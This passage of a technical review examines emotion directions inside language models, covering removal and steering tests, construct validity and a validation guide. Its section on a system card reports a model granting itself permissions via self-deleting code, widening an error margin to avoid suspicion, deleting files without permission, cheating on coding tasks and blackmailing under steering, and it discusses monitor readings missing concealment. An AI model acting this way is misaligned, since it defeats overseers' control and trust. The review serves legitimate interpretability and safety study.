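| Squared length changed, random directions | 0.77% | 0.35% |
| Extra loss when the changes match in size | 2.4 points | 1.1 points |

The losses of more than 9 points are hard to interpret because removing the emotion directions changed the activations 6 to 23 times as much as removing random ones. Khan and colleagues therefore repeated the test, deleting only enough of the emotion component to match the size of the random change. The losses were then only 2.4 and 1.1 points larger for the emotion directions than for the random ones.

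The matched result shows that a change along the emotion directions does more harm than an equally large change elsewhere. It doesn't measure the model's total dependence on these directions, because the matched test deleted only part of the emotion component, roughly 40% in the smaller model and 20% in the larger one, judging by the squared lengths. The total dependence could be close to 9 points or well below it. A better comparison would delete seven directions that are unrelated to emotion but account for just as much of the activations' squared length.

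Even the matched result is fragile. After correction for eight comparisons, the extra loss on tweets remained significant in both models, but barely so in the larger one (p = 0.042). On film reviews, the extra losses of 0.66 and 0.57 points were not significant after correction. The emotion directions also captured 57 to 59% of the squared length of a sentiment direction computed from positive and negative tweets. Removing them therefore removed much of the models' general sentiment information, which could explain the loss even if the models did not use information about particular emotions.

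Radwan reports much larger effects for the valence axis he built from nine emotion names. He removed this axis at every layer and every token, then tested how well three models' activations distinguished positive from negative film-review sentences.

| Model | Before removal | After removal | Largest average loss expected from random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 88.0% | 82.5% | under 1 point |
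| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.4% | 68.6% | under 1 point |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 50.5% | under 1 point |

Radwan measured these accuracies with a classifier trained on unaltered activations and applied to the altered ones, not from the models' own answers. If the classifier relied on the valence axis, it would fail after the removal even if the model had another copy of the information. Setting the readings to zero could also have moved nearly all the sentences to one side of the classifier's threshold. That would produce an accuracy near 50%, as in Qwen3-8B, whether or not the sentiment information was gone. Training a new classifier on the altered activations would show how much of the information remained, and having the model classify the sentences itself with the axis removed would show whether it needed the axis.

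Radwan's random controls are also weaker than those of Khan and colleagues. He used three random directions per model and matched their length to that of the valence axis, but removal deletes the same component however long the direction is. He did not match the amount deleted. His figure of 196 standard deviations above chance for Qwen3-8B relies on a spread estimated from only three directions.

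Tigges and colleagues' removal test on Pythia is still the clearest evidence that a model depends on a sentiment direction, because they measured the model's own classifications. However, they had tuned that direction to change the output, which creates a separate problem.

### When an intervention uses an idle pathway

An intervention can change the output through a part of the model that ordinary text never activates. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in 2023 for experiments that replace an activation's component along a direction with the component from another text.

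Suppose a model's activations have two entries. The first is +1 in joyful text and −1 in sad text, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 in all ordinary text, but a later layer would make the model write cheerful words if this entry rose above 1. The direction (0.71, 0.71) separates the two kinds of text perfectly, with readings of +0.71 for joyful text and −0.71 for sad text. Adding two units of it to a sad activation changes (−1, 0) to (0.41, 1.41), and the model writes cheerful words.

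The direction passes both tests, yet the model never uses it on ordinary text, because only the first entry carries the information and only the second affects the output. Removal can mislead in the same way. Removing the direction from a joyful activation turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5). If a later layer also responds to negative values in the second entry, the output changes, and the model appears to have depended on the direction.

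A difference of means gives some protection. In this example it is (2, 0), where the second entry is zero because its average is the same in joyful and sad text. A direction tuned to change the output can include the second entry, and the tuning favors including it. This may partly explain why the direction Tigges and colleagues tuned did better than the difference of means when they swapped components between reviews.

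Strong steering can cause a similar problem even with a difference of means, by pushing readings far beyond their usual range. Choi and Weber may have had this problem in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, where they steered Llama 3 70B between joy and anger. They trained classifiers to tell the two emotions apart, took the directions from the classifiers' weights and added them at three layers while the model responded to "Write one sentence." Three people then rated 80 sentences on a scale from 1 to 10, without knowing how each had been steered.

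| Steered toward | Emotional tone (10 = most positive) | Coherence (10 = natural prose) |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 7.29 | 8.45 |
| Anger | 1.08 | 2.43 |

The difference in tone is very large, and the raters agreed closely. But most of the angry sentences were barely readable, and about 40% of their recognizable words were expletives. The model did not write as angry people usually do, so the result is weak evidence of how it represents anger in ordinary text. Choi and Weber suggest that steering pushed the activations into regions the model had never encountered. They hoped to avoid those regions by passing through neutral on the way to anger, but this did not make the sentences more coherent.

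The experiment also had no unsteered sentences or random directions for comparison. Llama might write fairly cheerful sentences without steering, in which case steering toward joy may have done very little. The experiment shows that steering in opposite directions gave very different results, but not how much each direction contributed to the difference.

Steering may activate a pathway that the model doesn't use on ordinary text. A researcher can reduce this risk by measuring the range of readings along the direction in ordinary joyful and sad text and keeping steered readings within that range. It also helps to check whether activations in later layers resemble those for naturally joyful text, since a normally idle pathway would probably make them unusual.

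### Predicting when steering will fail

Steering often fails even when a direction separates its anchor texts. In Radwan's tests, adding the valence axis changed the sentiment of generated text in Llama and Mistral models, with rank correlations of up to 0.45 between steering strength and sentiment. In Qwen and Gemma models, the correlations were below 0.05. Radwan attributes this to differences between model families, but Khan and colleagues did shift sentiment answers in Qwen models after removing the neutral component from their direction. Radwan's method doesn't remove this component, which may explain the weak correlations in Qwen. The two projects used different Qwen versions and measured different outputs, so this explanation still needs testing, which would be easy to do.

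Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for signs that would predict when steering is unreliable. He computed steering vectors for 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. Each vector was the average difference between the activations for two opposite answers to the same question. For most behaviors, adding the vector made the intended answer more likely on average, but it made that answer less likely on about a third of the test questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviors.

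Two measurements predicted which behaviors would respond well to steering. One is how closely the pairs' difference vectors agree, measured by their average cosine with the overall vector. When the differences point in many directions, their average is short and represents few of them well. Individual differences were about twice as long as their average for the most steerable behaviors, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences had equal length, these ratios would correspond to average cosines of about 0.5 and below 0.25.

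The other measurement is separation, the distance between the two classes' means along the vector relative to the spread within each class. If the classes overlap heavily, any single shift large enough to move most of one class into the other's range will overshoot for some texts.

Sentiment should be a fairly good candidate by the agreement measure. Du and colleagues found that the shared direction accounted for 17 to 30% of the squared difference between a good and a bad version of an event, which corresponds to cosines of about 0.41 to 0.55. Their models and texts differ from Braun's, so the comparison is rough.

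However, a researcher can raise the agreement artificially. Braun compared seven types of training prompt, which varied in whether they included the answer, an instruction or five worked examples. Adding the same instruction or examples to every prompt made the individual differences agree much more, but it didn't make steering more reliable. Steering moved 29 to 43% of test questions the wrong way, depending on the type of prompt. Noël's directions had a similar weakness, since they were almost identical across tasks with the same introductions. High agreement is therefore a good sign only when the pairs of texts really differ from one another.

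These tests all used one layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested which layers and concepts respond to steering in five models, using 24 families of prompts with one-word answers. Billa applied each model's final output step to activations from earlier layers and scored each layer by how often the correct word already ranked first. A concept's highest score across layers predicted how strongly it would respond to steering, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Prompts about continents scored about 0.7 and responded strongly, while most concepts about odd and even numbers scored below 0.05 and hardly responded.

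Part of that correlation comes from the many concepts that had scores near zero and did not respond at all. Among concepts with scores above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in two of the smaller models, but it stayed above 0.8 in larger ones.

Billa also found that a trained classifier could identify a concept in Gemma 2 2B with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including the first, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. He argues that steering works when the direction lines up with the words the model is about to produce. Claude's emotion vectors meet this condition to some extent. When Sofroniew and colleagues applied the output step directly to the vectors, "sad" favored words such as "grief" and "tears", and "desperate" favored "urgent" and "bankrupt".

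Alignment with output words can't fully explain the effects of steering with emotion directions. Berg and Kaiser steered at the middle layer, where steering had no effect on Billa's factual completions in Gemma 2 2B, and still changed which zone the models chose later. A valence direction may influence a choice by changing how the model evaluates the options, without making any emotional word more likely. Billa's score is therefore more useful for predicting whether steering along an emotion axis will change the model's next words than for ruling out an effect on its decisions.

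## Whether the direction represents emotion or something correlated with it

A direction can separate joyful stories from sad ones, and change a model's behavior when added to its activations, without representing joy. The direction also includes whatever else sets the joyful stories apart. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, the direction for pain has a cosine of 0.24 with joy, 0.16 with anger and 0.00 with calm. Its cosine with the directions for ocean, bread and music is at most 0.03. The joy, anger and calm directions all came from first-person sentences ending in "I feel:", so the sentence format doesn't explain why joy is closer to pain than calm is. Pain and joy are both intense, which may be what the two directions share. Moving an activation toward pain would also make it look slightly more joyful.

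Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for whether a measurement captures what it is labeled as measuring. Emotion directions have at least four plausible interpretations. The table shows each one for Claude's "desperate" vector.

| Interpretation | What a high reading indicates | What it predicts in a test case |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion concept | Desperation is relevant to the text | A low reading for a trapped character who stays serene |
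| Situation | Someone has few options and is under pressure | A high reading for that same character |
| Expected success | The model expects its approach to fail | A low reading while the model writes a good letter for a desperate character |
| Word probabilities | Words such as "urgent" are likelier to come next | No effect of steering on choices that involve no emotional words |

Sofroniew and colleagues favor the view that the directions represent emotion rather than something correlated with it. They use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behavior modelled on those of a person feeling an emotion, which arise from abstract representations of emotion concepts. Their best evidence is that vectors derived from stories about fictional people also predict which activities Claude prefers, and that adding them to its activations changes how often it cheats on programming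 tasks. Anthropic suggests that teaching models not to associate failing software tests with desperation could make them less likely to write hacky code. That suggestion makes most sense if the vector represents something close to desperation.

### Emotion readings in a system card

Anthropic used emotion vectors partly to assess the welfare of Claude Mythos Preview in its April 2026 system card, a report on its tests of the new model. The researchers wrote 450 questions about the model's circumstances, such as how it feels about a conversation ending, and took readings at the token just before each reply. They grouped the vectors into six clusters, including joy and sadness, and set the zero point at the average reading on simple factual questions.

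Earlier Claude models had about the same joy and sadness readings on questions about themselves as on messages from distressed users, with higher sadness and lower joy than on factual questions. Mythos Preview's sadness reading was clearly lower on questions about itself than on the distressed messages. Rewording 90 of the questions in positive terms lowered its sadness reading only from 0.014 to 0.007 and raised its joy reading from −0.004 to 0.

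Anthropic also compared the readings with another model's ratings of the emotion expressed in the replies. The correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.46, so the best-matched reading accounted for only about 21% of the variation in the ratings. Some of the largest mismatches came from replies that described an emotion without expressing it. In one, the model wrote that it felt something like resistance but "not distress exactly". The other model gave this reply a low rating for expressed emotion, while the readings for depression-related concepts were two standard deviations above average. The vectors may have responded to distress as a topic, whether or not the model claimed to feel it.

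Another result suggests that the readings can reflect the user's problem. When the researchers asked Mythos Preview which of two tasks it would enjoy more, its choices correlated most with "awestruck" and "triumphant" readings. When they asked which task it could help with more, its choices correlated most with "desperate" readings, at 0.48. The model presumably chose people in desperate situations as those most in need of help.

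Anthropic treats agreement between the readings, the model's behavior and the model's own reports as modest evidence that all three reflect how the model processes its situation. It doesn't treat the readings as evidence for or against subjective experience.

### Are the vectors a shadow of the situation?

Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that the model may organize its representations around features of a situation, such as how few options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. People describe situations in emotional language, so vectors computed from emotional stories would partly capture these features even if the model had no separate representation of emotion.

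Suppose a model represents a situation with two numbers, one for how few options remain and one for how closely someone is watching. Stories about desperate characters average (1, 0) and other stories average (0, 0), so the "desperate" direction, which is the difference between these averages, is (1, 0). Steering works because adding this direction makes the model act as if it had few options. But a model that is hiding a mistake from a monitor and still has plenty of options is at (0, 1). Its "desperate" reading is zero, so a safety tool based on that reading would miss the hidden mistake.

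Peiris bases the argument on three sets of results in the Mythos Preview system card.

- **Destructive actions.** Anthropic took real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and had it continue from just before that point. Adding "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common and deliberation less common. Adding vectors for frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect, as did vectors for character traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious". Anthropic suspects that negative emotion makes the model stop and think, much as people ruminate. Peiris notes that perfectionism is not an emotion and proposes that all these vectors put the model in a careful, risk-aware context.
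- **Failed tasks.** When the model tried to prove an unprovable inequality, the "desperate" reading rose, then fell once the model settled for a trivial special case. It rose again when the model doubted this approach. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings then increased as the model confidently presented a proof that was wrong. Peiris argues that a positive emotion makes little sense here because the model had achieved nothing, while the situation had clearly changed from being stuck to presenting finished work.
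- **Concealment.** In one session, an early version of the model gave itself permissions it wasn't supposed to have, using code that deleted itself afterwards. In another, it accidentally saw the answer to its task, submitted that answer and widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion. Anthropic analyzed these sessions with sparse autoencoder features and found active features for strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion. It reported no emotion readings for them.

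Peiris sees a conflict between the destructive actions, where negative emotion was protective, and the failed tasks, where it sometimes came before cheating. But the functional-emotions account is about particular emotions, and there is no reason to expect every negative emotion to have the same effect. In Sofroniew and colleagues' blackmail test, adding "desperate" and subtracting "nervous" both increased blackmail, so these two negative emotions had opposite effects.

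Peiris replies that this flexibility makes the account hard to falsify. The objection is fair unless researchers predict in advance what each emotion will do. But it applies equally to Peiris's alternative, because Peiris chose descriptions such as "a decisive agent with a clear path" after seeing the results. Without an independent way to measure the situation, some description of it will fit almost any reading.

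The wrong proof is also weak evidence, because people often feel satisfied with wrong answers they believe are right. Peiris makes a better point about the steering experiments, in which Claude sometimes cheated under "desperate" steering while its writing stayed composed. Functional emotions are supposed to include patterns of expression, so the lack of visible desperation counts somewhat against the functional-emotion account, although desperate people can also act calmly.

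Cheating increased sharply in this experiment, but Peiris later describes the reverse of that result, saying that the steering changed the tone of the output and not the behavior. The error matters because Peiris uses the example to argue that emotional steering may leave dangerous behavior unchanged.

The two interpretations may also overlap more than Peiris allows. According to appraisal theories in psychology, emotions depend on how a person evaluates a situation, including whether it threatens their goals and whether they can cope. On this view, having few options under pressure is a large part of desperation. The example of the serene character in the first table would still distinguish the two interpretations, because the character's emotion doesn't match the situation.

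### Comparing emotion vectors with features

Peiris proposes running the emotion vectors on the two concealment sessions. If their readings stay flat while the features for concealment are strongly active, the emotion vectors don't capture the information that matters for safety. The session with the self-deleting code is especially useful. Anthropic trained a version of the model to describe activations in words, and its descriptions changed from excitement while the model built the exploit to strategic language while it hid what it had done. These descriptions can include invented details, so a second method would help check them.

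A flat result on the check would show that a safety team can't rely on these readings to detect concealment. It would be weaker evidence about what the "desperate" vector represents, because under the functional-emotions account, an emotion needn't drive every bad action. The check should also include Sofroniew and colleagues' "emotion deflection" vectors, in case the model represents an emotion that it doesn't show.

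Peiris also suggests checking whether features for cheating become active before the "desperate" reading rises in the failed tasks. If they do, or if both rise together, Peiris would conclude that desperation correlates with cheating but doesn't cause it. Timing alone can't establish this, because an emotion normally follows the recognition of a situation and can still influence what happens next.

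The quickest test would use only the directions. Anthropic compared the feature for "unsafe and risky code" with its emotion vectors and found that the ten most similar were all negative and high in arousal. The closest three, "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", had cosines of 0.13, so each accounts for only about 1.7% of the feature's squared length. Peiris recommends the same comparison for the concealment features. But the argument concerns all the emotion vectors together, and many small overlaps could add up. A better test would measure the share of each feature's squared length that lies in the span of the emotion vectors, and compare it with the share that lies in the span of an equal number of random directions.

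Anthropic used emotion vectors again for Claude Mythos 5, whose system card appeared in June 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos*, the main finding was that the model presented as happier, with more joy and tranquility. This result is ambiguous in the same way, because the model may associate questions about itself with happier emotions, or it may treat them as a less threatening kind of conversation.

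### Expected success

The readings during the failed proof are also consistent with a simpler quantity, the model's estimate of its chance of success. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) looks for this quantity in Qwen3-8B using 300 synthetic conversations. In each, a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. Once the player has worked out the rule, the researchers take the next paragraph and subtract the average activation before the rule is satisfied from the average after it. In the dash example, they subtract the average over the words before the dash from the average over the words after it.

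The resulting direction separated the two parts of a paragraph with an AUROC above 0.95 for rules that the researchers had held out. This test has a weakness, because the words after the dash also come later in the paragraph. A direction that measured position would do well on it too. The results on other tasks are more convincing:

- On competition mathematics problems, readings taken before the model answered whether its solution was correct separated confident from unconfident answers with an AUROC above 0.75.
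- Readings fell just before the model changed course with words such as "Wait".
- Correct code had higher readings than the same code with its lines shuffled or with bugs added.
- Steering toward high value made the model more confident and less likely to change course, and steering toward low value did the opposite.

The direction also responds to requests that have little to do with joy. Among 55,000 chat prompts, readings were highest for tasks such as extracting a number from a passage into a fixed format, and among the lowest for questions such as whether Taiwan is part of China. If a joy axis overlapped with this direction, a model could score higher on joy when extracting data than when discussing politics.

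Han, Chalmers and Izmailov make a related claim in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026) about "functional welfare", meaning how well or badly things are going for a system relative to its goals. They trained several models with rewards and punishments in a maze of emotionally neutral symbols, then computed one vector for rewarded paths and another for punished ones. The punishment vector aligned with negative emotion concepts and made words about failure more likely. Steering with it caused negative self-reports, uncertainty, refusals and excessive changes of course. The reward vector had the opposite effects. Swapping the rewarded and punished symbols gave similar results, so the effects don't come from the symbols.

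These effects also appeared in models without maze training. Han and colleagues conclude that training uses a representation the model already had. Among answers of similar confidence, readings on the axis were higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones, so the axis measures more than confidence.

The paper describes the two vectors as nearly antiparallel, but this depends on the layer. In one Qwen model, the lowest cosine at any layer was −0.947, while the average across layers was −0.210. Each vector is a contrast between one type of path and the other two types, so three evenly spaced groups would give a cosine of −0.5 by construction. The vectors are much closer to opposite than that at the layer with the lowest cosine, but given the average, they can't be at many other layers.

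Expected success may well be part of what a valence axis measures. That would explain why "desperate" activation fell as soon as the model found an approach, even a bad one, and why "satisfied" activation rose with a wrong proof. Expected success is less likely to explain all 171 vectors, since a single quantity can't distinguish grief from embarrassment. Eulogies would help separate success from sadness. When the model is writing a good eulogy, a success axis should read high, while a sadness axis should still indicate sadness.

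### Word probabilities

Sun and colleagues propose lexical mediation, a more mechanical explanation for the effects of steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, 83.4% of refusals began with "I", usually as part of "I can't", compared with 4.6% of compliant replies. Many compliant replies began with "Here" or "Yes". If steering along an emotion axis makes "Here" more likely and "I can't" less likely, the model may comply for reasons unrelated to emotion.

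On a set of harmful requests, the strongest steering toward higher arousal reduced the refusal rate from 87% to 5%. Many replies at that strength were abnormal text, but the effect was also clear at lower strengths. At two-thirds of the maximum strength, the refusal rate fell from 86.5% to 59.5%, and the share of prompts where a typical refusal word was the most likely first word fell from 91% to 68%.

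To test whether words typical of refusal or compliance affect refusals, the researchers froze the scores of 21 such words at their values from the first step of each reply. Without steering, this reduced refusals from 86.5% to 26.0%, while freezing 21 random words had no effect. With arousal steered slightly downward, freezing the refusal and compliance words reduced refusals from 90.0% to 44.0%.

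Refusal therefore depends heavily on these words, but the experiment doesn't establish that steering works through them. Steering still raised the refusal rate when the words' scores were frozen, by 18 points compared with 3.5 when the words were free to vary. The frozen scores probably included some of steering's effect, since steering was active at the first step. Freezing the scores at their unsteered values would separate that part from the rest.

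The positions of the words on the two axes are also hard to reconcile with the steering results. The average refusal word was at −0.011 for valence and −0.007 for arousal, and the average compliance word was at +0.012 and about zero. By these figures, the groups differ about three times as much in valence as in arousal, yet arousal steering affected refusals more consistently. The paper also gives an angle between the groups that would make arousal the larger difference, so this evidence is unclear.

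Sun and colleagues don't claim that lexical mediation is the only mechanism. Berg and Kaiser's experiment suggests that it isn't, because steering changed choices between zones with meaningless names. Lexical mediation is most plausible when a particular opening word commits the model to a course of action, as in refusals.

Steering along the valence axis changed arousal as well as valence. At full strength, steering toward positive valence raised the text's valence by 0.75 on a five-point scale and its arousal by 0.49. Steering toward negative valence also raised arousal, by 0.22. Strongly pleasant or unpleasant writing tends to be more intense, so some of the rise in arousal is unavoidable.

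An emotion direction can be useful even if it represents something that only correlates with emotion. Khan and colleagues used emotion readings to correct Qwen's sentiment answers, which improved its accuracy. But this correction didn't consistently beat one that used only the model's own preference for "positive" over "negative", so the readings may have added little beyond general sentiment.

### Testing a valence direction in a maze

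The most complete test of construct validity for a direction of this kind comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*. They studied a direction for good versus bad outcomes and asked whether it measures the valence of what happened. They divided the evidence into four kinds:

- *Convergent validity*: readings agree when the same outcome appears in different forms.
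- *Discriminant validity*: readings stay the same when something irrelevant changes.
- *Nomological validity*: readings relate to other quantities, such as future reward, as the interpretation predicts.
- *Causal validity*: the model's behavior depends on the direction, beyond changing when someone steers along it.

The model makes 15 moves through a text maze, where one kind of tile adds 15 points and another subtracts 15. During the game, an unavoidable wind carries it to one of these tiles. In half the games, a message identifies the tile three steps beforehand. After the wind, the model is told its score change either as a number (+15 or −15) or as a sentence stating that the wind added or subtracted fifteen points. All the models could correctly report whether their score had gone up or down.

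The researchers computed the direction by subtracting average activations after bad outcomes from those after good ones, using 100 maze layouts. They tested it on 200 others. To measure how well a direction transfers to another condition, they calculated how much of its advantage over guessing it keeps:

share kept = (AUROC in the new condition − 0.5) ÷ (AUROC in the original condition − 0.5)

In Qwen3-4B, a direction derived from numbers had an AUROC of 0.670 on numbers and 0.648 on sentences, so it kept 87% of its margin above chance (0.5). A direction derived from announced games had an AUROC of 0.830 on announced games and 0.580 on unannounced ones, so it kept only 24% of its margin.

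| Model | Number to sentence | Sentence to number | Announced to unannounced (number) | Announced to unannounced (sentence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 87% | 69% | 24% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87% | 88% | 30% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 161% | 37% | 34% | 68% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 97% | 83% | 55% | 71% |

The transfer from numbers to sentences, which Li and colleagues treat as good convergent evidence, is weaker evidence in three of the models than the percentages suggest. Gemma's direction had an AUROC of only 0.579 on numbers, so its 161% is a ratio of two small advantages over chance. The Qwen directions had AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.69, although both models identified the sign of the score change correctly every time, so these directions captured only a little of what the models represented about the outcome. GPT-oss-20B, with an AUROC of 0.942, provides the strongest evidence.

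Transfer from announced to unannounced games is much worse, even though the model receives the same score report in both. If the direction measured only the valence of the outcome, the earlier announcement shouldn't matter. The directions computed separately from announced and unannounced games also differed in Qwen3-4B. In a version without score reports, their noise-corrected cosine was 0.75 at the chosen layer.

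Some of the loss occurs because unannounced games are harder to read with any direction. Even a direction computed from unannounced games had an AUROC of only 0.670 on them in Qwen3-4B, which is 0.170 above chance. The direction from announced games was 0.080 above chance, or 47% of that. The same calculation gives 51% for Qwen3-8B and 48% for GPT-oss-20B. About half of the achievable discrimination was still lost in these models, which is a smaller loss than the 24% figure suggests.

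Li and colleagues also replayed announced games after changing a single sentence. Replacing the announcement with its opposite slightly reversed the average difference between good and bad outcomes one turn after the wind. Replacing the sentence about where the wind had carried the model reduced that difference by only 18%. But the comparison favored the announcement, because it named a good or bad tile, while the other sentence gave only a coordinate and these games had no score reports.

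If the direction measured anticipated value, the difference between good and bad announcements should grow as the wind approaches. It grew in three of the four models but shrank in Gemma. The direction added almost nothing to predictions of the model's remaining score. It contributed at most 3.7% of what the full predictor explained, below the 10% minimum the researchers had set for a substantial contribution.

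### Causal tests and the effect of training

To test causation in Qwen3-4B, the researchers measured how far a bad announcement shifts activations along the direction, then added that shift in games without an announcement. This changed 3.8% of the model's moves, while shifts of the same size in eight random directions each changed at most 1%. The effect was therefore specific to the direction, but small compared with that of a real bad announcement, which changed about 41% of moves before the wind.

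They then removed the direction in announced games. Models that expected good outcomes and models that expected bad ones chose different moves at a rate of 0.313 without the removal and 0.303 with it, so the announcement's effect was almost unchanged. Removing the direction at three layers also made little difference. The model could be steered along this direction, but its response to the announcement hardly depended on the direction where it was removed. The tests covered only the last token before each move, so attention heads could still have retrieved the announcement from earlier tokens.

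The researchers next trained Qwen3-4B in a maze using Han and colleagues' reinforcement-learning setup, which rewards successful moves, and then repeated the tests.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share kept, number to sentence | 87% | 97% |
| Share kept, announced to unannounced (number) | 24% | 40% |
| Contribution to predicting the remaining score | 3.3% | 37.6% |
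| Announcement's effect lost after removal at three layers | 1.8% | 19.3% |

After training, the direction was much more closely related to future reward, and the model depended on it more. This supports the expected-success interpretation for the trained model. But the earlier announcement still affected the readings, so the direction was not a pure measure of the outcome.

The size of the change depended on the training settings. In a second run with smaller batches, the contribution to predicting the remaining score rose to only 8.8%, below the researchers' threshold. Li and colleagues also used different contrasts from Han and colleagues, so their weak result before training does not directly refute the claim that a welfare axis already exists in untrained models.

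The effect of the announcement in the maze study rules out only the interpretation that the direction measures how good or bad an outcome is, regardless of how the model found out about it. The direction could still represent valence in another sense, since appraisal theories predict that the same outcome will feel different depending on what a person expected. Someone who has known for a week that they will lose their job may react differently from someone who learns it today.

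The announcement would support an appraisal interpretation only if it changed readings in the way a particular theory predicts. Such a theory might predict that an unexpected loss reads as worse than an expected one of the same size. Li and colleagues measured how well a direction ranks outcomes in each kind of game, which doesn't establish whether surprise makes the readings more extreme.

Anyone using a joy–sadness axis to compare conversations would first need to make a similar decision about what it should measure. Suppose one user mentions a rejection at the start of a conversation and another mentions the same rejection at the end, after several hints. If the sadness readings differ, the difference is an error in a tool meant to measure how bad the news is, but it could be correct in one meant to measure a reaction to the news.

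## How to validate an emotion axis before using it

Several decisions come before testing an axis, including whether a sadness reading should depend on when a user learned bad news. The tests come from studies of emotion directions and other work on probes, and the seven steps here put them in a workable order.

Suppose a team wants to use a joy–sadness axis to compare the emotional tone of customer reviews for different products and to alert staff when someone's message to a chatbot expresses despair. The axis and every number given for it are invented.

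The thresholds for success are partly a matter of judgment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that they may lack a theoretical basis. A team should therefore set them based on how it intends to use the axis, before seeing any results.

### Step 1: Write down the claim

The claim should state what a higher reading means, which texts it applies to, and which changes should not affect the reading. For the invented axis, the team writes that people would rate a passage with a higher reading as more joyful and less sad. Changing the topic, length, formality or liveliness shouldn't change the reading if people's ratings stay the same.

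A claim about an emotion axis is specific enough to test if someone else can name a result that would refute it. "The axis captures joy" is too vague, because a lively text, a successful task and a cheerful character could all count as evidence for it.

The team also limits how far an irrelevant change can move the average reading. It sets zero at the average reading for ordinary passages and uses the standard deviation of those readings as the unit. The limit is 0.3 units, and the team expects joyful and sad passages to differ by about 2 units.

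### Step 2: Fix the anchors, layers and tokens

Before looking at the test texts, the team fixes the anchor texts, the band of layers, the rule for combining tokens, the zero point, the unit and the pass marks. A second person who follows the written description should get the same readings. If two reasonable interpretations of the description lead to different conclusions, the axis fails.

Small details of a measurement procedure can strongly affect its scores. Noël wrote 12 versions of an earlier procedure for measuring evaluation awareness, all consistent with its published description. They differed in choices such as how to encode line breaks and whether to drop tokens that contain only spaces. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variation in scores, more than any other single source. In his main analysis, differences between the models accounted for 0.8%.

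The invented axis averages the directions from four anchor sets. After correction for split-half reliability, the pairwise cosines between these directions are 0.72 to 0.85, above the team's minimum of 0.70. The team uses separate texts to choose layers 22 to 26 of a 40-layer model, and averages the readings over every token in a passage.

### Step 3: Test new topics and natural text

The test texts need to cover new topics and include at least two kinds of writing that people produced for their own purposes. The axis should pass on each kind separately, since a high average can hide a failure on one of them. A typical failure is an AUROC near 1 on generated stories and near 0.5 on real messages.

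*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) describes three controls for probes that might only detect vocabulary. It lists them for moral concepts, but they suit emotions equally well:

- Leave every text containing a given word, such as "funeral", out of the anchor texts, then test on those texts.
- Paraphrase the test texts without changing their meaning.
- Construct texts in which a likely surface clue, such as sentence length, no longer goes with the label.

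In this invented example, the axis separates joyful from sad passages with an AUROC of 0.97 on stories about new topics, 0.93 on reviews and 0.92 on chat messages. Paraphrasing the messages lowers the chat score to 0.91. The team required at least 0.85 in every test, so the axis passes.

This step also checks the scale, because a reading as high as a typical story's is unusual in natural text for some emotions and fairly common for others. In Hollowell's comparison of story readings with natural text, the median gap was 2.08 standard deviations and the smallest was 1.01. If the natural-text readings follow a bell curve, about 2% of natural tokens score above the story average for the median emotion and about 16% for the weakest.

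Hollowell treats this result as scale calibration and not as independent evidence of what the vectors mean, because they came from the same stories. A stronger test uses people's ratings of new passages. The invented axis gives these results:

| People's rating, from 1 (very sad) to 9 (very joyful) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reading (invented) | −2.9 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

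The readings are in the right order, so the axis can rank passages, but equal distances along it don't represent equal differences in joy. A two-point difference in rating corresponds to 1.9 units at the sad end and only 0.5 at the joyful end. The team therefore fits a curve that converts readings to estimated ratings, then checks the curve on passages it did not use for fitting.

### Step 4: Compare the axis with simpler methods

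A high AUROC means little if a much simpler method achieves the same result. *Excess Separability* (2026), on detecting benchmark questions that a model saw in training, requires repeating the test with randomised labels and comparing the result with that of the strongest classifier built from surface differences in the text. An emotion axis also needs to be compared with static embeddings, an ordinary sentiment classifier and random directions.

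Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, set pass criteria for their probes before running their tests. They trained the probes on five Qwen2.5 models to predict, before the model answered a question, whether ten sampled answers would disagree. A probe had to reach an AUROC of 0.65 at some layer and beat both shuffled labels and a classifier that used only the question's words. It also had to have an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.60 on the final token's embedding, before any layer had run.

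A finer follow-up compared each probe with the word-based classifier at the first layer where the probe became informative. In 12 of 24 combinations of model and question set, the probe did no better than the classifier. Those probes may have detected only what the question was about. Noël notes that such comparisons can favor a text classifier, because it learns from the test's own labels while a difference of means does not. Training the classifier on the anchor texts would make the comparison fairer.

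For the invented axis, the team adds pairs of messages that use nearly the same words but differ in emotion because of a "not" or a changed fact.

| AUROC (invented) | Chat messages | Pairs with nearly the same words |
|---|---|---|
| Joy–sadness axis | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Sentiment classifier | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Static embeddings | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Best of 200 random directions | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The axis beat every alternative on the second set, as the team required. On ordinary messages it was hardly better than the sentiment classifier, which takes less compute and is therefore the better choice for anyone who only needs to sort such messages. The axis would have failed if static embeddings had matched it on both sets, because it would have added nothing to the meanings of individual words.

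### Step 5: Separate joy from correlated concepts

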